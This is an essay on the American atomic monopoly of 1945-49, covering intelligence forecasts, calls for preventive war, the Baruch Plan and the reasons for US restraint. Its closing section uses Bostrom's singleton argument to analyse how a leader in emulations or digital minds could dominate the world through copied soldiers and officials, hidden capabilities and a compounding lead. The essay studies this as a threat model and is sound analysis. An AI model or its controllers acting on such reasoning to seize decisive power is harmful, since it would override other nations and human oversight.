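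The CIA's analysts went wrong mostly because they relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium. They had good evidence to the contrary from an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, who reported that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use outside a nuclear programme, and 30 tons a month could help produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts decided that the Soviets could not have the ore for that much.

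They also assumed that the Soviet project would take about as long as the American one had. Steury points out that the Soviets had spies and captured German scientists, and knew that a bomb could work. Hanson expected this kind of leakage to keep leads short. But the Soviet crash programme still took four years, because even with a stolen design the Soviets had to mine uranium and build reactors.

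### Calls for an ultimatum or an attack

The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known advocate of using the monopoly, though scholars still disagree about what he advocated. Perkins (1994) collects his statements in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, to establish a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. In public he proposed a threat, telling the Royal Empire Society in December 1947 that the West should form a powerful alliance and invite Russia to join on the alliance's terms or face war. He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". By May 1948 he had changed his mind, and wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

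That November, Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. Nigel Lawson, a pupil there who later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, remembered him calling for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Russell had begun with a condition, "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in". Lawson answered that Russell expected the policy to persist.

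Perkins concludes that Russell publicly advocated a conditional form of preventive war, which Russell thought would probably not lead to fighting. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, thinks even this conclusion overstates Russell's position. He compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession, not to a prosecutor who asks the court to impose it. The philosopher Douglas Lackey objected that the ultimatum demanded so much of the Soviet Union that making war conditional on its refusal made almost no difference.

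The condition matters less the more likely the Soviets were to refuse. Russell was proposing a dangerous bluff if he thought the chance of refusal was 10%, but a war with a short delay if he thought it was 90%, as he may have by May 1948. He did not treat it as a bluff. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," according to The Spectator (1996). He added that nobody can threaten war without being prepared to fight one.

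Stalin's behaviour suggests that he would have refused. The monopoly made him cautious. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, and withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 after a dispute at the United Nations. But Holloway argues that Stalin also became less willing to compromise, because he feared that giving way would invite more pressure. He blockaded Berlin in June 1948, more than a year before he had a bomb. Truman responded by sending B-29s to Europe, though they could not carry atomic weapons.

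The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, reportedly went further than Russell. He is quoted as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" and as asking why the bombers should wait until five o'clock when they could go at one. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) says that *Life* magazine printed this in 1950. Blitz traces it to a *Life* article, "Passing of a Great Mind", which appeared after von Neumann's death in 1957. If that is the original source, the quotation is second-hand and he could not correct it. Even the earlier date is after the monopoly ended.

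The most famous official statements in favor of starting a war date from 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, the air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college for recommending an attack. Time's *Background For War* reported his claim that he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week.

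During the monopoly, the argument took place mainly in classified papers. In December 1947 a board that had studied the Bikini atomic tests advised the government to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike an enemy preparing an atomic attack. Gentile reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the paragraphs proposing this for Truman to consider and told him the decision was political. Truman, who wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," never adopted the idea.

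In *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of the political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, Blackwell writes that Quester also counted Winston Churchill and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, among the advocates of preventive war. Quester thought few people argued for it in public. The strategist Bernard Brodie similarly remembered the advocates as a "very small but earnest minority".

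### The Baruch Plan

Two years before the Berlin crisis, the United States offered to share control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the full speech.

Baruch proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, do all research on atomic explosives, and run every plant able to make bomb material. This would have made inspection much easier, because any such plant run by a government would be a violation, whatever its purpose. An equivalent body for emulations would have to run every server farm able to hold large numbers of them.

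Governments that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and the five great powers could not use their vetoes to escape it. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working. Baruch explained that a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon.

The Soviet Union replied five days later. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto. Without it, the United States and its friends could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's account. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that even delegates who applauded Baruch called the plan's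 removal of the veto "unrealistic" in private. The Soviets abstained when the commission voted at the end of December, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Suppose the Soviet leaders valued a world without atomic bombs at 6, a world in which both powers had them at 5, and a world in which only America had them at 0. Accepting the plan would get them 6 if America kept its promise, but 0 if they stopped their own project and America then found a reason to keep its bombs. Refusing and building their own bomb would get them 5, so they should accept only if they thought there was more than an 83% chance that America would disarm. Stalin surely did not think so. With similar values, the Americans would have been just as unwilling to disarm first and trust the Soviets not to build a bomb in secret.

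Better terms might not have produced an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, indicates that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

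Historians disagree about whether the offer was generous. *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) treats it as an attempt to lock in an advantage, since America would have kept its bombs for a time while nobody else could build any. Even after disarming, it would have had the only scientists and engineers who had ever made one. But the United States also offered to put its own plants under foreign management and give up a weapon that no other state could yet match, which a government bent on domination would hardly have done. The plan looks like a sincere offer on terms that put nearly all the early risk on the other side. A leader in digital minds might make a similar offer, and its rivals would have the same reason to refuse.

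Washington kept proposing limits that suited it. Maurer writes that the Eisenhower administration wanted a ban on nuclear tests partly to stop the Soviets from catching up in test data, and that the talks on limiting long-range missiles began as an attempt to freeze Soviet numbers while America was ahead. The Soviets refused such deals until they had nearly caught up. They signed a partial test ban in 1963, after closing the gap in atmospheric testing. Later treaties also favoured the United States, though less obviously. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for example, banned land-based ones but allowed them on ships and aircraft, where America was stronger.

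This pattern is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain a leader by treaty. The leader wants to sign while it is ahead, but the follower wants to wait until it has caught up, and emulations could give the leader a decisive advantage before that happens.

### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs explains much of America's restraint. In 1946 and 1947 the United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union from the air even if it had wanted to. The shortage explains less about later years. The American stockpile grew to 299 bombs in 1950 and 841 in 1952, while at the end of 1949 the Soviets had enough plutonium for only their second and third bombs. The United States could probably have used its advantage more effectively just after the monopoly than during it, but it still did not attack.

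The Soviet army better explains American restraint throughout the period. It could not reach the United States, but it could take Western Europe, which America had just fought a war to free, so the Soviets had a deterrent even before they had a bomb. The threat worked because Americans cared about Europeans and needed their industry. A leading power that needed no foreign workers might have cared less about losing Europe.

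War-weariness is harder to separate from a lack of troops. By 1948 the United States had about 115,000 soldiers and airmen in Germany. To beat the Soviet Union, it would have had to carry out another great mobilisation, invade Europe a second time and then occupy the largest country on Earth. Few voters probably wanted that so soon after the last war.

Allies also had a say, because under the early war plans the bombers would fly from bases in Britain, Egypt and India. Longer-range B-36s, which could fly over the Arctic from American bases, began to arrive in June 1948, but only in small numbers. Allied opinion still mattered in November 1950, when Truman seemed to suggest that he might use the bomb in Korea and the British prime minister flew to Washington to ask for reassurance.

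Quester gives more weight to morality. According to Blackwell, he holds that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. NSC 68, a strategy review that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, offers some support for this. They rejected a surprise attack as repugnant to many Americans and "morally corrosive", and doubted that victory would lead to a satisfactory peace. Still, Truman refused to start a war but had approved the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and his planners were ready to burn Soviet cities if war came. Their moral objection was to striking first, and it protected the Soviet Union only as long as nobody managed to redefine a first strike as self-defence, as the Bikini board had wanted to do.

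Truman had moral reasons not to attack the Soviet Union, but it is hard to say how strong they were, because he never had a good military case for attacking. His generals were telling him that bombing alone would not win a war.

The mistaken forecasts probably mattered as well. A leader whose advantage is about to expire has a reason to use it, but Truman's advisers thought the monopoly would last until about 1953. They could put off deciding whether to use it at no apparent risk, and by the time they knew better the monopoly was over. This may explain why so much of the open talk of attack dates from 1950. Yet a visible deadline was evidently not enough by itself to lead to war, since NSC 68 warned that the Soviets would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years and still recommended rearmament instead.

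Quester judged that even a successful preventive war would have been far from a permanent solution. The United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union or bomb it again whenever it rebuilt its laboratories, and then do the same to the next country that tried to build a bomb.

### Bostrom's use of the case, and its limits

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the United States during its monopoly as an example of a human government that may have had a chance to form a singleton and did not take it. He wrote that it could have built up its arsenal and used threats, or if necessary a first strike, to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. He also thought it could have used its strong position to negotiate a world government, with the Baruch Plan as a mild version.

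The example is weak evidence of what a state with the advantage in Bostrom's question would do, because the United States may never have had that advantage. It may have been unable to win without unacceptable losses. The case better supports his point that the prospect of losses holds governments back than any claim about human moderation.

Emulations would remove several obstacles that Truman faced. Atomic bombs could destroy a Soviet city but not govern it, while copied soldiers and officials could do both. The leading power would also need no draft or allied bases once it had enough hardware and robots. Grace observed that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its bombs, no small group within it could easily have done so. A small group with an army of copies might be able to dominate the world.

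A four-year lead in digital minds could also give a much larger advantage than the American nuclear lead did. From 1946 to 1949 the American stockpile doubled about every eight or nine months. If a leader's capabilities doubled every three months while a rival followed the same path four years behind, the leader would be about 65,000 times as capable as the rival.

Other differences favour restraint. Before 1949, no state could have retaliated with nuclear weapons against an American attack, but nine states have them now. Emulations, unlike bombs, could also earn a leader a fortune through trade. On the other hand, a leader might hide its emulations from its rivals, whereas the whole world knew about the American monopoly after Hiroshima.

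One case could not settle the question even if the conditions were identical. If half of all governments in that position would attack, a single trial would still end in restraint half the time. Nobody can rerun the 1940s with more bombs, a weaker Red Army or a less scrupulous president to find out which of these mattered. Which country held the monopoly might matter most. If Quester is right, the Soviet Union survived the monopoly partly because a liberal democracy held it, and his explanation gives no reason to expect the same restraint from Stalin.
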